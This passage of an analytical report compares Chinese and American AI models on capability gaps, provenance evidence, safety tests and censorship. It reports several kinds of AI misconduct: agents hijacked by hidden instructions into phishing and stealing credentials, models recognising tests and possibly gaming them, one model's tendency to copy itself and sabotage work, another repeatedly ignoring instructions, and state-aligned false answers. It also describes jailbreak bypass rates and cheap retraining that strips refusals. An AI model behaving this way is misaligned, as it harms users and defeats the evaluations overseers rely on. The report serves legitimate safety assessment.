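| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months, 8 index points |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leading closed models, Artificial Analysis index | 11–12 points |

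### Three per cent and nine months

Two other figures that circulated widely in autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. News reports in October put the gap at about 3%, the smallest on record, while a November headline put the lag at up to nine months.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) credits the 3% figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, and 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) gives the scores behind it. The analyst Robert Lea compared the best Chinese and American results on LiveBench, a public ranking of language models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. The firm had put the gap at about 15% early in the year and 9% in May, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the June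 figure of 6%.

The fall from 15% to 3% is good evidence that Chinese models improved on LiveBench, but weaker evidence of how far behind they remain. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Scores also bunch together near the top of a scale, which can make a gap look smaller. The DeepSeek model lost 18.9 points against 16.6, or about 14% more.

Percentages from different tests don't agree either. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and in May Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9%. On some scales, such as Epoch's index, a percentage has no meaning because the scale's numbers are arbitrary. Eight points on that index is about 5% of GPT-5.5's score, but the same gap would be well under 1% if Epoch had fixed the scale at 1,130 and 1,150 instead of 130 and 150.

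The nine-month figure comes from the headline of Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published on 27 November. Its origin is less clear than that of the 3%. The figure is part of a warning that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months" in the future because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

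A day earlier, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) had reported the delays behind such worries. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but might now delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. For illustration, a company that starts three months behind and releases its next model six months late could be nine months behind just before that release. Ahmed's figure may rest on something else.

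The two claims are compatible because one describes a difference in scores on a single test in September and the other describes a possible future delay. Even if both described the same moment, a 3% gap could take nine months to close when progress on the test is slow.

### What the files disclose and what they leave out

All these estimates use only a model's scores. The downloaded files also show how the developer built it. Anyone can count the parameters in the weight files and use the configuration file to work out how many are active at a time. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or under 4%, are active at a time.

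The files also show the attention design, which is how the model relates each token, or piece of text, to earlier ones. In ordinary attention, the model stores data about every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention compresses that data to a fixed size. Kimi K3 mixes the two, and Cross reports Moonshot's claim that this cuts the growing store of data by up to 75%. Outsiders can check this. If three quarters of the layers use linear attention, one would expect a saving of about that size, and running the model on a long document would confirm it.

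The files also show the model's numerical precision, because each block of numbers is labeled with its format. The label gives the precision of the published copy, but the developer may have trained the model in a larger format.

Before a model's weights are released, even basic facts about it come second-hand. The figure of roughly 3 trillion parameters for GLM-5.5, for example, comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Some facts stay second-hand after the release, because the weights don't include a count of the training tokens, a list of documents, invoices or a record of the chips. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, which nobody could have learned from K3's files.

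### Checking the cost of DeepSeek V3

DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, shows how much outsiders can learn by combining the files with a developer's claims. In its technical report, DeepSeek reported training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

A standard rule estimates the arithmetic in a training run:

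training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the work done for each parameter and token. The model needs one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and about four more operations to work out how to change the parameter afterwards. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

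Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10²⁴ for the updated version of March 2025 and labels the entry "Confident".

The reported 2.788 million chip-hours could have supplied that much arithmetic at an ordinary level of efficiency for a large training run. They equal about 10 billion chip-seconds, so each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations per second. An H800's theoretical maximum is about 990 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek would therefore have used about a third of the 16-bit maximum, or a sixth of the 8-bit maximum. V3's training used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, so the true share is somewhere in between.

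The check shows that DeepSeek's account is physically possible and requires no secret breakthrough in efficiency. It would also have ruled out a large understatement, such as a claim of 300,000 chip-hours, because the run would have needed about 460,000 even at the full 8-bit speed.

But only one of the three inputs, the number of active parameters, comes from the files. DeepSeek supplied the figures for tokens and hours. If the company had used twice as many of each as it reported, the division would give the same speed. The check can't identify the chips either, because a different mix of hardware could have done the same arithmetic.

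The weights are even weaker evidence of what DeepSeek spent. DeepSeek multiplied its GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got about $5.6 million. Much of the press took this as the cost of developing V3, though DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the machines. The published weights would look the same if DeepSeek had spent ten times as much on failed runs before the successful one.

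Still, outsiders know far more about V3 than about most closed models. Epoch marks the training compute of many American models as "Unknown". It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, about 19 times its estimate for V3, but labels that figure "Speculative", along with its figure for Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max. Outsiders know more about V3 partly because DeepSeek also published its token count, the most important number missing from the weights.

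### Working out where a model came from

Published files can also show whether one open model descends from another. Training a model from scratch starts with random numbers, so two models trained separately will end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same structure and learned from the same text. If a developer instead trains a finished model further, most of its weights change only slightly. A near match between two models' weights is therefore very strong evidence that one came from the other, or that both came from a common ancestor. Researchers can usually tell which from the release dates.

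Published weights make some developers' statements easy to check. Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on GLM-5.2's base model, and anyone can download both models and compare their weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion, which suggests that Moonshot trained K3 further. Comparing the weights would show whether it did.

The evidence of copying weakens when the models have different structures or when someone has tried to hide the copying. A developer can reorder a network's internal units without changing its answers, and then the numbers in the files no longer match position by position. Researchers then have to rely on patterns that survive such changes, such as how widely the numbers vary in each layer.

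In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI used that pattern to argue that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns. Huawei's research laboratory denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model, and said it had complied with the licences of the open-source code it used. A correlation between layer patterns is much weaker evidence than a match between billions of individual weights, because similar training methods might produce similar patterns.

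Tokenizers provide narrower evidence. A tokenizer contains a long, ordered list of text fragments, and two companies are very unlikely to produce the same list independently. An identical list therefore shows that one developer reused the other's tokenizer, but developers can legitimately do this and still train their own network from scratch. Comparing tokenizers also doesn't help establish whether one model was distilled from another, because the student model learns from the teacher's text and can process that text with any tokenizer.

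Distillation from a closed American model is much harder to establish from the files. The student may have a completely different structure from its teacher, and outsiders don't have the teacher's weights for comparison. That leaves the style of the model's output as evidence. Soon after DeepSeek V3's release, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's answers would explain this, but so would training on ordinary web pages, since by 2024 the web was full of text that people had copied from ChatGPT.

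DeepSeek gave the second explanation in material published with its 2025 *Nature* article on R1. It said it had not deliberately included synthetic data in the base model's training, but that some of the web pages in the training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The weights can't show which account is right, because they don't record where a sentence came from.

A model's weaknesses can also hint at how it was trained. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that K3 does well on general tests and much worse on hacking, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who collected Claude's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming but few of hacking. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable.

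The pattern is consistent with the accusation, but also with a company having put little effort into its models' hacking skills. DeepSeek's models were already weaker at hacking than at general knowledge in CAISI's 2025 tests. The jump in attack-building from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows how much that skill depends on what a developer works on.

The best evidence would be OpenAI's and Anthropic's own records of who sent which prompts and what the models returned. Outsiders who have only the Chinese weights can't check what the companies say about those records.

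### What a score leaves open

Distillation doesn't invalidate a score. If GLM-5.3 can build a working attack, defenders have to plan for that wherever the skill came from. The skill's origin matters when someone uses the score to judge the developer, for example to estimate how strong Chinese AI would be without American models to learn from.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into two parts. One is homegrown and comes from domestic computing power, talent and data. The other derives from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and help from American models in the research itself. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A three-month lag can't answer that. If a Chinese laboratory depends heavily on American outputs, its progress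 might slow soon after theirs did. If it mostly uses its own methods, it might catch up in a few months. The two laboratories could publish models with identical scores.

Anthropic says that unauthorised distillation of American models is helping Chinese rivals close the gap quickly, and cites this in calling for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). According to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), wider use of distillation could undercut American curbs on chip sales, because Chinese developers can build on the capabilities of their American rivals. That possibility doesn't show how much of their progress so far came from distillation.

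Events outside the files may be more informative. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to those companies' models as OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access. The Business Times quotes a person familiar with GLM-5.5 who blames its delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If that is true, Z.ai needed outputs from American models to keep to its schedule, which no benchmark could have revealed. That wouldn't prove Z.ai was unable to build the model without them. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

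Later delays will be harder to interpret because the American rule restricting Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. A late or disappointing model could reflect a shortage of computing power, a shortage of outputs from American models to train on, or both.

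## Tests of safeguards and security

A skill such as hacking is more dangerous if the model will use it for anyone who asks. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which is a model-level safeguard. A company that hosts a model can add system-level safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous prompts or answers. Outsiders test these protections with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. They also test for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it works for the attacker instead of its user.

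For most Chinese models, the public has to rely on outsiders' tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a Reuters report on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The review covered 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them. The company had published those results by launch for only nine models (1.1% of the 857). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

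The percentages probably make the leading models look worse than they are. The total averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include many small models and variants, and few developers anywhere would write a separate safety report for each. But leading models have gaps too. GLM-5.2, for example, had no such results at launch.

The companies may also have run tests that they kept private. China requires a content security assessment before a company offers a model to the public, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes further assessments that companies can register for, run by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concludes that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather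 than a research priority. If so, that would help explain the low count, because a company that tests to satisfy a regulator has little reason to publish the results.

Some of the outside testing comes from China. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, runs its own safety evaluations of leading models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, but that safety against loss of control, meaning a model acting against its operators' wishes, was stagnating.

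### DeepSeek's models in 2025

The worst results for a Chinese developer came from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

CAISI tested for hijacking by running agents in a simulated environment and exposing them to malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole users' login details.

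A business can't work out how often its agent would fail from the twelvefold ratio alone. R1-0528's rate would be 12% if the American average were 1%, and 96% if the average were 8%. The American average can't have been much above 8%, since no rate can exceed 100%, but R1-0528's rate could have been almost any percentage.

DeepSeek's V3.1 was newer than R1-0528 and did better on most capability tests, so DeepSeek had made its models more capable over the summer without making them more secure.

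### GLM-5.2's mixed results

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, though not on every test. CAISI measured its security and safeguards in five ways.

| Test | Design | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with public attacks | Best of 31 known attacks for each model | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Automated search for attacks that work on the particular model | Withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, fewer than closed American ones |
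| Malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Building attacks as an agent | 10 ExploitBench tasks, up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Private set, with and without a public jailbreak | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, many more than American ones |

In the first hijacking test, the model worked as an office assistant with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hid attacks in all three to try to get the model to carry out four malicious tasks. For each model, task and kind of material, CAISI chose the best attack on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, because an attack that worked by luck on the first set would otherwise have looked more effective than it was.

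GLM-5.2 may still be open to hijacking despite its perfect score. As a rule of thumb, an attack that fails in all of n independent trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 3/n, or 3% after 100 failures. A developer can also train a model to resist attacks that are already public. The tailored attacks are therefore a better guide to what a determined attacker could do, and GLM-5.2 was weaker against them than the closed American models were. That comparison covers only one malicious task hidden in one kind of material, with five runs of the search.

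The two hacking tests used very different requests, which may explain why their results look contradictory. CAISI wrote each of its 30 requests to state a malicious or unauthorised purpose clearly. ExploitBench tasks call for an attack but have no malicious framing, much like a request from a security researcher. GLM-5.2 apparently responds more to the stated purpose than to the work itself, so an attacker who leaves out the purpose could get the same help as a researcher.

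Kimi K3 behaved similarly. Forkast reports that when CAISI and UK AISI tested it shortly before its weights were released, its safeguards "did not prevent" it from attempting to exploit flaws, and it helped with offensive operations "without pushback". Refusing all such work would hinder defenders, who build attacks to find out which flaws they most urgently need to fix.

The public jailbreaks were of little use against GLM-5.2. They often made its answers less detailed, so someone who got past a refusal might get a vague reply. CAISI recorded whether the model complied and measured detail by counting the relevant keywords in each answer. It did not measure the accuracy of the biology answers. GLM-5.2 gave more detailed answers than the American models, but the test can't show whether those answers were correct or would have helped anyone do harm.

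With only 30 hacking requests, each answer changes the score by more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a new family of open models, describes a larger test that compares them with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 88 safety tasks, with 16,458 scored answers per model. Another 311 tasks test agents, and that comparison also includes GLM-5.2. Some of these tasks are harmless jobs that an agent should complete, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

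A bigger sample reduces random error but not systematic grading errors. In *K2-Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra graded every answer on the 88 tasks. If it tends to grade evasive answers as helpful, that bias will affect the results whether the sample has 30 answers or 16,000.

### Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.3

University and independent researchers have examined a wider range of dangers than CAISI. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot AI released without a safety evaluation of its own. It found that Kimi K2.5 was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas where the same knowledge serves both legitimate science and weapons, but refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The model performed well on hacking tasks but didn't seem to match the best models at finding and exploiting flaws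 on its own. The researchers were concerned about its ability to sabotage work and its tendency to copy itself, though they saw no sign that it had long-term malicious goals.

GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards and much greater hacking skill. In an analysis Anthropic published on 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

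Anthropic also compared how well GLM-5.3 and its own Claude Mythos Preview build attacks. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 built 50 working browser exploits (12%) and Mythos Preview built 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be chance. The web-hosting company Donweb repeats these counts in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). A second test used 100 randomly chosen tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes from the analysis, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

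Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers and lawmakers regard GLM-5.3 as dangerous. It also chose the bypass techniques and the tests. Other researchers can download GLM-5.3 and check its results, but few could check those for the closed Mythos Preview.

Some independent evidence supports the findings on capability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multistage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an openly available model but still behind the leading models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Unlike a poor refusal rate, this weakness can also harm users who have asked for nothing dangerous.

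Evidence of real harm is harder to find. According to Donweb, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after the release of its weights. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a known attack is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it is limited evidence that the model is safe, because attackers rarely announce which software they used and a model running on an attacker's own machine leaves no records with Z.ai.

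### Downloaded models and hosted ones

Most of these comparisons set a Chinese model without added filters against an American model with them. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the publicly available versions of the American models, including any filters their developers had set up for particular subjects. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 without added filters, as they would run for someone who had downloaded them. Anthropic likewise compared GLM-5.3 with "safeguarded" Claude models.

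This is a sensible way to measure the risk from a downloaded copy. A would-be attacker can choose between a Chinese model on a rented server and an American model behind its developer's filters, and will probably choose whichever helps more. A company that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines also needs to know how the model behaves without outside protection to decide what safeguards to add.

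The same results don't show how safe Z.ai's own service is, since the company may run filters there that the weights don't include.

The tests also do not show whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully. Suppose two models have had identical safety training and each refuses 70% of harmful requests, but one runs behind a filter that catches 90% of the remaining harmful answers. The filtered service will give harmful answers to 3% of these requests, and the model without a filter to 30%. A reader who saw only those two figures might conclude that one developer's training was ten times better.

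The biology results are especially hard to interpret for this reason. American developers may have biology-specific filters, so GLM-5.2's higher answer rate could come from weaker training, the missing filter or both. Its advantage over other Chinese open-weight models is more informative, because CAISI ran all of them without filters.

An evaluator could separate the two effects by testing the American models with their filters off, as CAISI did in its capability tests. The evaluator could also compare GLM-5.2 with an American open-weight model, such as gpt-oss, run the same way.

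A third approach is to test one model with and without its developer's filter, but the tester has to keep everything else the same. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service with the official weights on another company's servers. Moonshot's service had a filter and let the model reason before answering, while the other setup had no filter and reasoning turned off. Either change could explain a difference in the answers, and finding out which would take two more setups, each with only one of the changes.

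### Why a refusal rate understates the risk

Someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals altogether, which even a perfect comparison of refusal rates would not measure. CAISI used only prompts to try to get past GLM-5.2's refusals, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

In the Kimi K2.5 evaluation, an expert spent about ten hours and less than $500 on computing to retrain the model. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 100%, the best possible score, to 5%. The retrained model kept nearly all of its abilities.

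A hosted model's refusal rate can understate the risk too, since an attacker may find a better jailbreak than the tester did. But the host can watch for the new technique, block it and close the attacker's account. Z.ai cannot do any of this for a copy of GLM-5.2 running on someone else's server.

Capability tests are a better measure than refusal tests of the danger from a skilled and determined attacker. Once such an attacker has removed the refusals, the model's ability limits what they can do with it, so the improvement in attack-building from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 matters more than any change in how often the two models refuse. Trained refusals still deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, and they protect users of services that run the published weights unchanged.

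Hijacking is different because the user is the victim. A company that runs GLM-5.2 as an office assistant has no reason to remove its protections, and someone who sends that assistant a malicious email can't alter the copy on the company's servers. The hijacking results are therefore closer to a direct estimate of the risk. Open weights still help the attacker, who can download the same model, practise on it in private as often as they like, and send only the attack that works.

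### Models that recognise a test

All these results depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in ordinary use. This has become less certain as Chinese models have developed evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested. In June 2026 the Singapore laboratory Neo Research reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American models in a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

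Neo Research used a version of a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or its continued operation. The question is whether the model will misbehave to protect itself. The Next Web gives the scores for evaluation awareness:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 60% |
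| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

The two news reports differ on what a score means. The Next Web writes that Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its answers in most cases. Chow describes only recognition and warns that it could lead to the gaming of tests. The difference matters because a model can recognise that a scenario is made up and still act as it otherwise would. To show that recognition changes behaviour, a researcher would have to vary the realism of the same scenario and see whether the model's choices changed.

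The scores may also miss some cases in which a model recognizes that a scenario is fictional. This recognition was visible in DeepSeek V4 Pro because its written reasoning described the scenario as probably fictional, but it would be harder to detect in a model that left it out of its written reasoning.

Claude's score was the highest, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models. But Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, told the South China Morning Post that Western companies such as Anthropic have invested heavily in research on this kind of risk, while Chinese companies have concentrated on capability.

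If a model suspects it is being tested, its refusal results could be misleading in either direction. It might refuse a request that it would answer for a real user, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also treat a hacking task as a harmless exercise and help more readily than it would in a real attack. This second effect could partly explain why GLM-5.2 was willing to work on all ten ExploitBench tasks, since a flawed program with its fix attached looks a lot like an exercise.

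Evaluation awareness also makes the apparent progress since 2025 harder to interpret. When CAISI tested R1-0528, Chinese models probably had very little of it, so the 94% figure likely reflects how the model really behaved. By the time of the GLM-5.2 tests, the previous version of that model already had an evaluation awareness score of 39%, so some of GLM-5.2's better record on malicious requests could come from recognising artificial ones. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this, because a model can recognise an artificial request it has never seen.

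In the same study, even a well-known, three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it failed against Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max. Alibaba had not published the weights of Qwen3.6-Max, so a filter on the company's servers may have helped block it.

With the weights, evaluators can read all of a model's written reasoning, whereas some hosted services show only a summary. They can also rerun a scenario hundreds of times with small changes until it looks like ordinary work. If Kimi K2.6 refuses a request in an obvious test but answers it in a realistic one, the realistic test is the better guide to how it will respond to users.

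## Censorship measured by asking questions

Chinese models refuse or sidestep harmless questions that are awkward for the Chinese government. Researchers measure this by sending a model a list of questions and scoring the answers. Published censorship rates for DeepSeek's main models range from 5% to 100%, largely because the studies choose different questions and count different things as censorship.

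### Four kinds of answer

A study may count it as censorship when a model refuses to answer, leaves out important facts, repeats an official position, or states something false. Suppose a researcher asks a model, "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" Liu was a Chinese writer who called for an end to one-party rule. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while serving a prison sentence for inciting subversion, and died in custody in 2017. The table shows whether three common scoring methods would count each of four bad answers as censorship.

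| Answer | Refusal count | Accuracy check | Talking-point score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: "Sorry, I cannot discuss this." | Yes | Depends on the study | No |
| Omission: "He was a literary critic who taught in Beijing." | No | Yes | No |
| Official position: "He was a criminal, and his prize was foreign interference." | No | Yes, if key facts are missing | Yes |
| Factual error: "He was a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons." | No | Yes | No |

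The first three answers are illustrations, but the fourth closely follows one that Pan and Xu got from a Chinese model in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They count a short reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They call an answer completely inaccurate if it lacks the key facts, so this measure covers both omissions and errors. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, has to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

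A model may answer badly because it lacks information, so a bad answer doesn't prove censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models discuss political figures, recorded some refusals in which the model claimed not to know the person. Likewise, a model trained on little text about Liu could simply have made up the answer about the Japanese scientist.

Factual errors are easiest to score when answers can be checked against public records. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese chatbots on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. One was that Taiwan's government had revoked the citizenship of the pro-China singer Huang An, and three of the five chatbots repeated it in English. The Decoder reports that across the whole test, the chatbots gave wrong or evasive answers 60% of the time in English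 and 67% in Mandarin. Because these totals combine errors with evasions, they don't show how often the chatbots said something false.

### CAISI's talking-point score

For its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The dataset also contains "narrative flags" that mark Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. CAISI's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of these talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question.

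An answer that repeats one of a question's four talking points, for example, would score 25%. A model that repeats a quarter of the talking points on every question gets the same average as one that repeats all of them on a quarter of the questions and none on the rest. A bare refusal repeats no talking points, so unless CAISI scores refusals separately, a model that refused every question would get 0%, the same as one that answered them all frankly.

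In the September evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American reference models. The underlying rates were fairly low, at least for DeepSeek V3.1. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for V3.1, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

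In December CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had by then added questions and narrative flags to the dataset, and it warns against comparing these scores directly with older ones, such as V3.1's 12%. On the enlarged dataset, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI calls the most censored Chinese model it had tested, scored about the same in Chinese as Kimi K2 Thinking.

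CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no talking-point score, so evidence on newer models has to come from elsewhere.

### Refusals and what replaces them

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the topics from events that China had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They usually asked each question in 100 separate conversations, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

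When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. DeepSeek refused less often than BaiChuan but gave more inaccurate answers. About 22% of its answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% of BaiChuan's and 6–10% for the American models.

These results come from an early generation of chatbots. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June of that year.

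DeepSeek R1 censors mostly by giving stock answers rather than by refusing. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gathered questions on sensitive Chinese topics from Reddit, Twitter and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They removed those that other companies' models classed as harmful and kept about 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 openly refused to answer 2.7% of these. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and predicted reunification.

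The researchers selected these English prompts because R1 censored them, so its censorship rate on them is 100%. The rate was 99.6% when the prompts were translated into Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Some drop was likely in any other language, since the selection was based on R1's English answers. A second set of 2,880 questions, 30 on each of 96 topics, is a better guide because the researchers didn't select them by R1's answers. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and two thirds of those on the Great Leap Forward, its least censored topic. But the topics came largely from articles censored in China, so this set doesn't measure how often R1 censors ordinary political questions.

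In newer models, slanted answers may be replacing refusals. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested several generations of Alibaba's small Qwen models. Over three generations, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while an AI judge's rating of how closely the answers followed the party's line rose to the top of a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda). Counting only refusals would suggest that the censorship had ended. The fall in refusals is more certain than the rise in slant, because Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

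Large Chinese models still refuse many requests for practical help with political activity. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests about lawful, nonviolent politics for *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They set each one in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models were Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max, Doubao and a DeepSeek model. The table shows the percentage of English requests that each group refused.

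| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight models (Llama and Qwen) | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it declined and pointed to official channels.

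The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people in support of the government more often (54%) than requests to criticise it without organising anyone (42%). Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors suppress calls for collective action more than criticism.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. Counting only explicit refusals would therefore underestimate the censorship that Chinese speakers encounter.

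### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu explain that Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment before launch and to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia, counts 611 generative AI services that had completed the required registration by November 2025.

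These duties apply mainly to services for the Chinese public. A company can meet some of them with filters on its own servers, and update those filters whenever the authorities ban a new topic. A released model doesn't include those filters, so it may answer questions that the company's Chinese app blocks.

The two can also behave alike. The Measures call for companies to prevent illegal content partly by retraining their models, and a company that uses the same weights at home and abroad also exports any censorship it trained into them.

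### In the weights or around them

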